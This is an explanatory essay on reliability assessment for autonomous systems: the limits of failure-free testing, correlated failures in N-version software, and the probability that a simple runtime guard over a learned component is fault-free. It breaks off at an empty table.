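# Probably Fault-Free Guards and Strong Dependability Claims for Autonomous Systems

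## Why testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare

A runtime guard checks another component while that component is running and can override it. Nuclear plants have long used guards this way, with one set of equipment to run the reactor and a separate emergency system to shut it down if conditions become unsafe. Engineers now use guards in machines that rely on machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

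In a simple case, learned software flies a drone, which counts as safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace. A geofence, a conventional program that runs alongside the flying software, compares the drone's position with the boundary and takes over the controls when the drone reaches it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a survey by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024), uses an unmanned aircraft of this kind as an example. The flying software will sometimes err, but the geofence is so simple that it may contain no errors. How rarely will the two together let the drone leave its airspace, and what evidence would justify the answer?

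Reliability engineers call the flying software the *primary system*, or channel A, and the geofence the *guard*, or channel B. A *failure* occurs when a system violates a critical property, such as staying inside the airspace. A *fault* is a defect in design or implementation that can cause a failure, such as a wrong sign in a formula or an overlooked requirement. A fault may remain in a program for years without causing a failure until particular inputs trigger it.

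A *demand* is an occasion that calls for a safety function to act. For the geofence, each arrival of the drone at the boundary is a demand. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a component fails on a demand drawn at random from real operation. This measure suits equipment that acts only occasionally, like the reactor's shutdown system. For equipment that is constantly in control, like the flying software, engineers usually count failures per hour instead. An *assurance case* is the document in which developers argue that a system is dependable enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, stresses that it must contain a convincing argument as well as evidence.

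### How rare is rare enough

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition (one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing) should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The European guidance text *AMJ25.1309 Change15* derives this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. It attributes about 10 percent of these accidents to the aeroplane's systems and concludes that all the systems in a new design should together cause no more than one serious accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can check that total without analysing all the systems together, so the text assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and it allows each one a hundredth of 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹. The International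 Federation of Airworthiness gives the same calculation and reports a European plan to apply the figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same number from the rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

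No target for self-driving cars is as well established as the one for aviation. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would mean about one death per billion miles, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A car 100 times safer than a human driver would cause about 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to the aviation figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also treats 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile as a likely target. An engineer working on driver-assistance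 functions, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), already had a target near this range, at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange such targets on a rough scale. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance 10⁻⁹. They suggest "exceptional" assurance, about 10⁻¹², for systems that might endanger human existence. They call these figures speculative, since the right value depends on how many copies of a system are in use and how much harm each failure does.

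### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

The obvious way to show that a system meets such a target is to run it and count failures. The best possible result is a long test without failures, and it is easy to calculate how strongly that result would support the claim that the system meets the target.

A component with a pfd of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent demands without failing. To claim with 95% confidence that a component's pfd is below p, testers need n large enough that a component with a pfd of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Claiming a pfd below 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, and claiming one below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000.

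The same rule applies per mile. In 2013 human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million. A self-driving car would have to cover that many miles without a death before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) takes this figure from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. Kalra and Paddock found that, depending on the claim about deaths or injuries, cars would need to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

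Confidence in this sense is a statement about the test: a bad system would probably have failed it. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good. To get a probability of that second kind one has to say what one believed beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini do so with Bayes' theorem. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and they describe the observer's prior belief about that rate by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system runs for a further t hours without failure is

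((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior knowledge (a = 1 and b = 0), this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Raising that chance to 99% would require 99,000 hours of failure-free running first.

Showing that a system has an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failure therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give the figure as "around 115,000". The table applies both calculations to their scale, assuming a single copy runs day and night.

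| Assurance | Failures per hour | Failure-free test for an even chance of lasting 1/rate hours | Failure-free test for 95% confidence in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 340 years |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | 340,000 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | 114 million years | 340 million years |

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years, and they thought ten copies was a realistic maximum for expensive flight computers.

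Developers make a program more reliable by repairing the faults they find during testing, but each further improvement tends to take much longer. Butler and Finelli examined this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the level that a flight-critical system would need. On that line, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing generally finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining ones almost never cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

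The one exception is when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can replay them quickly, which lets them compress centuries of operation into a feasible test. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that takes one input a day, with a tenth of a second to test each, needs about 1.3 years of testing for the same 10⁻⁹ target. They regard this as optimistic, because slow systems tend to do more computation per input. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot compress its operation this way.

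### What a valid test requires

All of these figures assume that the test hours are good evidence about the hours of operation that follow. Ensuring this takes some effort even when the target is only 10⁻³.

The demands have to be realistic, so testers must draw them at random from the *operational profile*, the mix of situations the system will meet in use, with each situation as frequent in the test as in use. Flying the drone about at random does not achieve this. If real drones mostly reach their boundaries in strong wind, a thousand approaches in calm air are weak evidence of the system's reliability. Reliability depends on the environment as well as the system. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

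Testers also need a way to judge correctly whether each test succeeded. To check whether the drone left its airspace, they need a measurement separate from the drone's own navigation, because otherwise they will miss every failure that a navigation error caused.

The third condition is that the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it may not if a program slowly accumulates internal state until something overflows, if attackers discover the program, or if its makers update it. Self-driving cars fit this condition poorly, since manufacturers retrain the software during road tests and then send the cars to new cities. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a car's safety rests mainly on a simple subsystem that does not change and does not use machine learning, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the learned parts change. They call this only a first approximation,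 because each update changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

If the program fails during the test, the developers will repair the fault, but the repair may introduce another. Strictly, they then need a new failure-free run before they can trust the program even as much as they did before the failure.

The profession already knows about these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a warning that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, although it also recommends such testing. In December 2025, a co-author of the paper by Zhao and colleagues complained in a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence. The co-author thought it better to ask how much the driving adds to what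 the makers could claim before it began.

### From rare failures to absent faults

Airliners nevertheless use software in critical roles, and their safety record is very good. Developers of this software rely on examining how it is built, rather than on 114,000 years of testing. They write down what the system must do and what they assume about its surroundings, show that the design meets those requirements and that the code matches the design, and look for anything in the code that should not be there. They aim to justify confidence that the software contains few or no faults.

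Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, so a program with no faults will not fail however long it runs. If an assessor is 95% confident that a program is free of critical faults, the chance that it ever causes a critical failure is at most 5%, whether it runs for an hour or a billion hours. No amount of feasible testing alone can support a claim about a billion hours. A 5% risk is much too high for an airliner, so Bloomfield and Rushby combine this prior confidence with a feasible amount of failure-free running to reduce it.

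Littlewood and Strigini were far less hopeful in 1993. They noted that the avionics guidelines set no numerical requirement for software errors because the committee behind them had found no estimation method it could trust. They also thought good practice fell far short of the assurance that numerical dependability targets require. They added that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its environment, and that this description may be wrong. They accepted that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought this was not yet possible for any problem. The later safety record of airliners does not fully answer them, since it shows that the software was good but not that anyone could have known this in advance. In 2026, Bloomfield still accepts much of their argument, because even when software is proved correct, engineers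 have to ask whether the models behind the proof apply and whether the tools that produced it are sound.

The argument from absent faults can hardly be made for learned components. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set by training. Developers can see that the network does well on its training examples and hope that it will do well on similar ones, but they have no strong method to guarantee it. Nobody can go through the weights and explain why the drone will turn back in every wind, as a reviewer of conventional code could try to do. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which can support claims about failure probabilities only down to somewhere between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶.

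One response is to make the learned component itself more trustworthy through better training, internal safeguards and closer examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness* perspective. Their own *dependability* perspective gives little or no credit to the learned component and relies on whatever surrounds it. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, October 2025) restates this position more sharply. It argues that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, check them from outside during operation, and aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". It also describes aligning opaque models as intractable, which is a stronger claim than the testing arithmetic supports. The arithmetic shows only that developers cannot demonstrate by testing that a learned component fails as rarely as an airliner's controls must,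 not that it fails often. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the two perspectives overlap, because a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to see the road.

The drone's geofence takes a position from a conventional navigation system, compares it with a stored boundary and, if necessary, hands control to a conventional guidance system. Engineers can state exactly what the geofence should do and examine every line of its code, so they can reasonably argue that it has no faults. For the flying software, they have a test record, which may support a claim of a one in a thousand probability of failure.

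## Why the failure rates of two fallible systems cannot be multiplied

Suppose tests show that the drone's flying software fails to turn back on one in 1,000 arrivals at the boundary, and that the geofence fails to act on one in 1,000. The drone leaves its airspace only if both fail on the same arrival, but the probability of that cannot be found by multiplying the two figures, which would give one in a million. If it could, each system would need only about 3,000 failure-free test arrivals, instead of three million for the pair.

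The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure of one does not change the other's chance of failure. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the flying software fails, multiplied by the probability that the geofence fails *when the flying software has failed*. The second probability may be much higher than one in 1,000. In a strong tailwind, for example, the flying software may turn too late because its developers underestimated the drone's stopping distance. If the geofence's programmer made the same mistake, the geofence will also act too late in the same conditions.

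### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Some thought that, because of the voting, each version could be less reliable than a single program used alone would have to be.

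In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program took simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

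The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about seven in 10,000 cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 cases with multiple failures, about 100 standard deviations fewer than observed.

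Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This omission made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teachers do not explain these faults.

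Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise. They criticised the short specification, the small acceptance test and the lack of strict rules for communication between programmers. Their own flight-control study used a 64-page specification and found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the flight-control study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They thought the long specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.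 They agreed that their procedures would not be adequate for life-critical software, and claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent for the problem they had studied.

The choice of problem raises a more serious doubt. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an effect called error masking. If a program combines several conditions with a logical "or", an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version. Even unrelated internal errors therefore tend to become visible together. The missile problem contains many "or" operations, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. He also thinks that some masking occurs in all programs, so a different problem would probably have reduced the dependence without removing it.

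### The NASA experiment

A later experiment answered part of the criticism. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers at four universities. The program estimated acceleration from sensors, some of which might be faulty. The researchers included Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method was closely related to the one in the UCLA flight-control study. After running each version on about 920,000 inputs, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

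Bishop reports that three of these versions with a majority vote failed, on average, only four times less often than a single version. Between 60% and 80% of the possible trios, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less.

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) compared the gains from voting in the two experiments. The average gain was 19-fold for the missile programs and ranged from twofold to 64-fold for the NASA programs across six sensor conditions. They also asked whether voting helps more when the individual versions are better. When they removed the worst missile programs one by one, the gain fell at first and then rose well above its starting point. In the NASA data, the gain was generally smaller in the conditions where single versions were more reliable. An engineer could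 not have used either project to predict the gain in the other.

The same NASA programs show that failures can coincide even when the programmers did not share a misunderstanding. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced failures to the programmers' misconceptions. The programmers had made related mistakes in 14 of the pairs of programs with correlated failures, and unrelated mistakes in a similar number. Several of the unrelated mistakes caused failures in the same situations, when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted error was small.

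### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Their model starts from all the programs that teams might write to a given specification. For each demand x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Later writers call θ the *difficulty function*. Its value is near zero for an easy demand and 0.5 for a demand that half of the programs would get wrong.

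Now pick two programs at random, with no influence of one choice on the other. On a particular demand x, they both fail with probability θ(x)², which is exactly what independence requires. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average pfd of a single program, so multiplying the pfds of two programs gives (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much demands vary in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. Two programs can therefore fail independently on every demand and still fail together more often than the product of their pfds. When one program fails, the demand was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

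Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which single programs fail twice in 10,000 demands on average. If failures were independent, five versions and a majority vote would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. With the variation in difficulty across demands that they thought reasonable, reaching that level took 17 versions. On a demand that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

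The model assumes that both programs come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, for instance in different languages or with different kinds of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the extension. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

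P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is again the product of the two average pfds. The covariance is positive if demands that are difficult for type A programs also tend to be difficult for type B programs. It is negative if type B programs tend to do well on the demands where type A programs do badly, and the pair is then more reliable than multiplying the pfds suggests.

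Covariance can be negative, as Littlewood and Miller found in data from an experiment with planted errors, although the covariance in the missile data was positive. Bishop describes how negative covariance can arise in a pair of reactor-protection programs, where one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so they never caused a failure together. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

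### A worked example

Suppose 1% of the drone's arrivals at the boundary are hard because of strong wind. The flying software and the geofence each fail on a tenth of the hard arrivals and never on the others. Each has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶.

If the two channels also fail independently of each other on the hard arrivals, both fail on 1% of them, so the joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. This is 100 times the product of the two channels' pfds, and the covariance accounts for 99% of it. When the flying software fails, the geofence has a one in ten chance of failing too, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

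In every row of the following table, the flying software behaves the same way and the geofence has a pfd of 10⁻³. The rows differ only in where the geofence's failures occur.

| Where the geofence fails | Joint pfd |
|---|---|
| Only on easy arrivals | 0 |
| With the same probability on every arrival | 10⁻⁶ |
| On a tenth of the hard arrivals, independently of the flying software | 10⁻⁴ |
| On exactly the arrivals where the flying software fails | 10⁻³ |

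Tests long enough to measure the individual pfds provide little evidence about which row applies. For example, a pair with a joint pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 arrivals without a joint failure.

Multiplication gives the right answer in the second row because all arrivals are equally difficult for the geofence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004) that difficulty needs to be constant for only one of the two channels. A guard with no faults meets this condition because its difficulty is zero everywhere. The possibility of such a guard leads to a bound that needs no estimate of the covariance.

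For channels that do have faults, Bishop and colleagues offer a more limited remedy. They studied a reactor protection system in which one channel contained software and the other only hardware. Engineers could divide the demands into fewer than 20 types and estimate the hardware's failure probability for each type, but they had only an overall pfd for the software. A cautious estimate assumes that the software's failures fall on the types of demand where the hardware is weakest. Applied to the drone, where the flying software's weakness in wind is known but the geofence has only an overall pfd, this method gives the 10⁻⁴ in the third row. It still assumes that the channels fail independently within each type of demand, so the true figure may be worse if some windy arrivals are harder than others.

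### What diversity can still offer

A second channel is still useful. Even at 10⁻⁴, the drone in the example leaves its airspace a tenth as often as it would without the geofence. Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of found multiple-version systems more reliable, on average, than single versions.

An assurance case, however, is about a particular system. In the missile experiment, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and a developer with only one trio cannot tell from the average whether it is a good one. The joint pfd of a particular pair depends on how much the two sets of failure-causing demands overlap, and developers rarely know either set. They can test the pair together, but they would again need three million failure-free demands to support a claim of 10⁻⁶.

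Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but did not rely on the diversity for certification. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

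### Learned models

The same mathematics applies if both channels use machine learning. The collection of programs that teams might write is replaced by the collection of neural networks that a given training method and set of examples might produce, depending on random choices made during training. The difficulty of an image is the proportion of those networks that would misread it. Training two networks separately amounts to drawing two from this collection. Unless every image is equally difficult, such pairs will on average fail together at a higher rate than the product of their error rates. A pedestrian half hidden by rain is probably harder for both networks than one in clear daylight.

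Different training data or sensors may reduce the covariance, which is one reason to use diverse perception in vehicles. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that a claim of low correlation needs positive evidence even when the channels have different functions and inputs, because the developers of both channels may find the same situations difficult.

A difficulty function is more practical to estimate for learned systems. The estimate requires many separately developed versions, which were hardly ever affordable when people had to write each one, but researchers can train many small networks fairly cheaply. Language models have also made conventional programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If one language model writes them all, they come from one development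 method, and Eckhardt and Lee's variance term applies in full. Researchers can estimate that term only from the demands they test. If the hard demands arise once in a million, a test set of 100,000 will probably contain none of them.

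## What it means for a guard to be possibly perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had two systems that could shut down its reactor. The primary one contained about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software had no faults, so the system only had to meet a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The secondary system was hard-wired, did much less and did not depend on software, so its design might have had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest that a regulator might accept this as very likely, but would not accept it as certain. Engineers could then give the claim a probability and combine it with the primary system's pfd. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits the idea to Littlewood.

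### The definition

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) ties the definition to a specific operating environment. The drone's geofence is therefore perfect if it would stop the drone on every arrival at the boundary that could occur in its intended use.

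In symbols, let w(x) be 1 if the guard would fail on demand x and 0 if it would not, and let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. The guard's pfd is then

pfd = Σ Q(x) w(x),

where the sum runs over all demands. The guard is perfect if w(x) = 0 for every demand that can occur, which makes its pfd exactly zero. A demand here is a whole episode, such as the drone's approach to the boundary and its turn back, and not a single reading of its position. A guard that fails only after an unusual sequence of readings is not perfect.

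Perfection is a property of the whole design, so it does not change from one arrival to the next, even though an imperfect geofence may succeed on one arrival and fail on another. Strong wind may make an imperfect geofence more likely to fail without changing the probability that the geofence is imperfect. The bound on the failures of a guarded system depends on this difference between failure and imperfection.

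The design includes everything in the channel, not only its code. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns, which they consider better understood than design faults and easy to add to the calculation.

### Correct programs that are not perfect

A program is correct if it does what its specification says. Suppose the geofence's specification requires a log entry every second, and the program occasionally skips one. The program is incorrect, but it may still be perfect, because a missing log entry never lets the drone out of its airspace.

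The opposite case, in which a program provably meets a wrong specification, is more dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for pumping fuel between tanks and used commands from whichever it rated as healthier. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault in it kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored this alarm unless both pumping computers had failed.

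Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistake in the requirements for judging a computer's health. A proof that each program met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake. They therefore judge perfection against the critical properties of the whole system, which engineers take from its safety case, rather than against a component's own specification. Engineers may write even these properties down incorrectly, but perfection still refers to the properties they should have written. An assessor has to allow for this possible mistake, so a valid proof is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it.

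A narrower definition is sometimes reasonable. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a subcontractor who wants to show only that the software meets the contract's specification, whether or not that specification is right. But whoever assesses the drone cannot treat the subcontractor's claim as a claim that the geofence is perfect.

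### Unused inputs, new environments and very rare failures

Suppose the geofence miscalculates positions above an altitude of ten kilometres, but the drone cannot climb above five. The program has a bug that no demand can trigger, so the geofence is perfect for this drone. In the formula, w(x) is 1 for some demands, but Q(x) is 0 for all of them. The claim depends on the drone's altitude limit as well as on the code, and the developers need evidence for both. Showing that the drone rarely climbs above ten kilometres would not be enough.

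If an operator installs the same geofence on a drone that can reach 12 kilometres, the geofence is no longer perfect, even though its code has not changed. But Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim that software has no faults carries over to any use with the same range of demands and the same required responses. Test results do not carry over so easily. If the drone moves to a region where strong winds are more common but no stronger than before, a perfect geofence's pfd stays at zero, but an imperfect one's may rise because the hard demands come more often.

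A guard that fails on average once in 10¹² demands is extremely reliable but not perfect. If it meets 100 demands in its life, the chance that it ever fails is about one in ten billion, and no feasible test could distinguish it from a perfect guard.

A claim of perfection may nevertheless be easier to believe than a claim of a very low failure rate. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) observe that someone who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour seems to admit that the system has faults, perhaps because it is complex. It is then hard to see how anyone could know that these faults cause failures so rarely. Someone who claims perfection can argue that the design is simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

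### Two meanings of the probability

The *probability of non-perfection*, or pnp, is the probability that a guard is not perfect. Its meaning is less obvious than that of a pfd because the geofence will meet many demands and may fail on some of them, but there is only one geofence design, which is either perfect or not.

One answer uses Eckhardt and Lee's collection of all the programs that teams might write. Littlewood and Rushby treat developing a guard as drawing a program at random from this collection. The problem and the development process determine each program's chance of being drawn, and the pnp is the probability of drawing an imperfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare the collection to an urn of white and black balls, with the black balls standing for programs that are not good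 enough. The imaginary teams must all work on the same problem, with similar competence and the same methods.

The other answer is that the probability is a degree of belief about one particular program. Zhao describes the program by a quantity that is 1 if it is imperfect and 0 if it is perfect. Nobody knows which value is right, and the probability is how strongly an assessor believes that it is 1.

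The two probabilities can differ. Suppose 2% of the geofences a process would produce are imperfect. An assessor who knows only this about a particular geofence should give it a 2% probability of being imperfect. If a reviewer then finds a critical fault in it, the assessor's probability rises to 100%, but the process's share of imperfect geofences is still 2%.

An assessor can also be unsure of the share, for example 90% confident that it is below 2%. Zhao points out that nobody can sensibly be 90% confident in their own degree of belief.

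Littlewood and Rushby use both kinds of probability and explain the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or chance in the world. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has *epistemic* uncertainty, which more tosses will reduce. The share of imperfect programs corresponds to the coin's bias. An assessor who thinks a share of 1% and a share of 3% are equally likely can use the average, 2%, as the probability that this guard is imperfect.

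### Whether anyone can know the number

Nobody can observe a pnp. No company will build thousands of geofences by the same process, and even if one did, it could not tell for certain which were perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo raise this difficulty about their own proposal. Even if a company's similar products have run for years without trouble, it cannot be certain that they had no faults. It is also hard to find out how well the standards for developing such software work. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that nobody expects safety-critical software to fail in operation, which leaves no failures to count. They propose an experiment to check whether confidence in fault-freeness predicts failure-free operation.

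A pfd is an idealisation too, since it is the proportion of failures in an endless series of demands. Zhao and colleagues mention this in their 2017 paper, but concede that readers may be less comfortable with an endless series of programs. The comparison shows that a pnp is meaningful, but not that anyone can measure it. Testers can run 3,000 demands, but they have no comparable sample of geofences.

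Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, suggested counting how many of a company's similar programs turned out to have defects, or how often a method of proof missed defects in similar problems. They saw no special difficulty in the statistics, but said nobody was collecting the data and there were usually too few similar programs. Fifteen years later, Strigini and Povyakalo said such evidence was still not widely available, although some organisations might have enough for their own use. They also argued that past products need not be known to be perfect, because a product that survived close scrutiny and a long working life probably has a pfd at or very near zero, which is enough for useful predictions about a similar product.

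Assessors who decline to estimate a pnp still assume a value for it. According to *What Does V&V Achieve?* (Rushby, 2010), conventional reliability assessment assumes that the software is certainly imperfect, which means a pnp of 1. Any lower value would improve the estimate of the system's reliability. This assumption is safe, but it may be far too pessimistic for a very simple guard.

Observation cannot confirm a claim of perfection, but a single critical failure refutes it by raising the probability of imperfection to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that this makes the claim fragile, but they consider it an advantage. When a product reputed to have no design faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the fault.

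These replies support a cautious, rough figure. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience assessing pnps and that they had little idea what values assessors would reach in practice. Bertolino and Strigini thought a probability of perfection above 90% plausible in only a few situations. In one, a program with few lines and very few branches does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and its developers have put great effort into checking it. In another, the claim covers only certain kinds of failure, which a proof rules out. A simple geofence comes close to the first description, but word processors and large telephone exchanges are far from it.

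### Surviving any length of operation

A pnp is useful even for a system with only one channel. A program can get through T demands without failure in two ways: it may be perfect, or it may be imperfect but happen not to fail. Bertolino and Strigini add the two probabilities:

P(no failure in T demands) = (1 − pnp) + pnp × P(no failure in T demands, if imperfect).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of survival is at least 1 − pnp, whatever the value of T and however often each kind of demand occurs.

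Over a long enough life, an imperfect program will almost certainly fail, so the last term approaches zero and the probability of survival falls towards 1 − pnp. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find a similar limit for software that has not yet failed. They consider an assessor who states only some prior beliefs and assumes the worst case consistent with them. As the number of future demands grows, the probability of survival falls to the lowest probability of fault-freeness that those beliefs and the test results allow.

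The following table uses Bertolino and Strigini's examples. The reactor has two demands a year for 30 years, the airliner type has 400 aircraft making 300 flights a year for 30 years, and the car model has a million cars making 300 trips a year for ten years. Each flight or trip counts as one demand. The middle columns give the probability that the system never fails for each pfd shown, and the last column gives the bound for a pnp of 10%.

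| System | Demands in its lifetime | pfd 10⁻³ | pfd 10⁻⁵ | pfd 10⁻⁷ | pfd 10⁻⁹ | pnp 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
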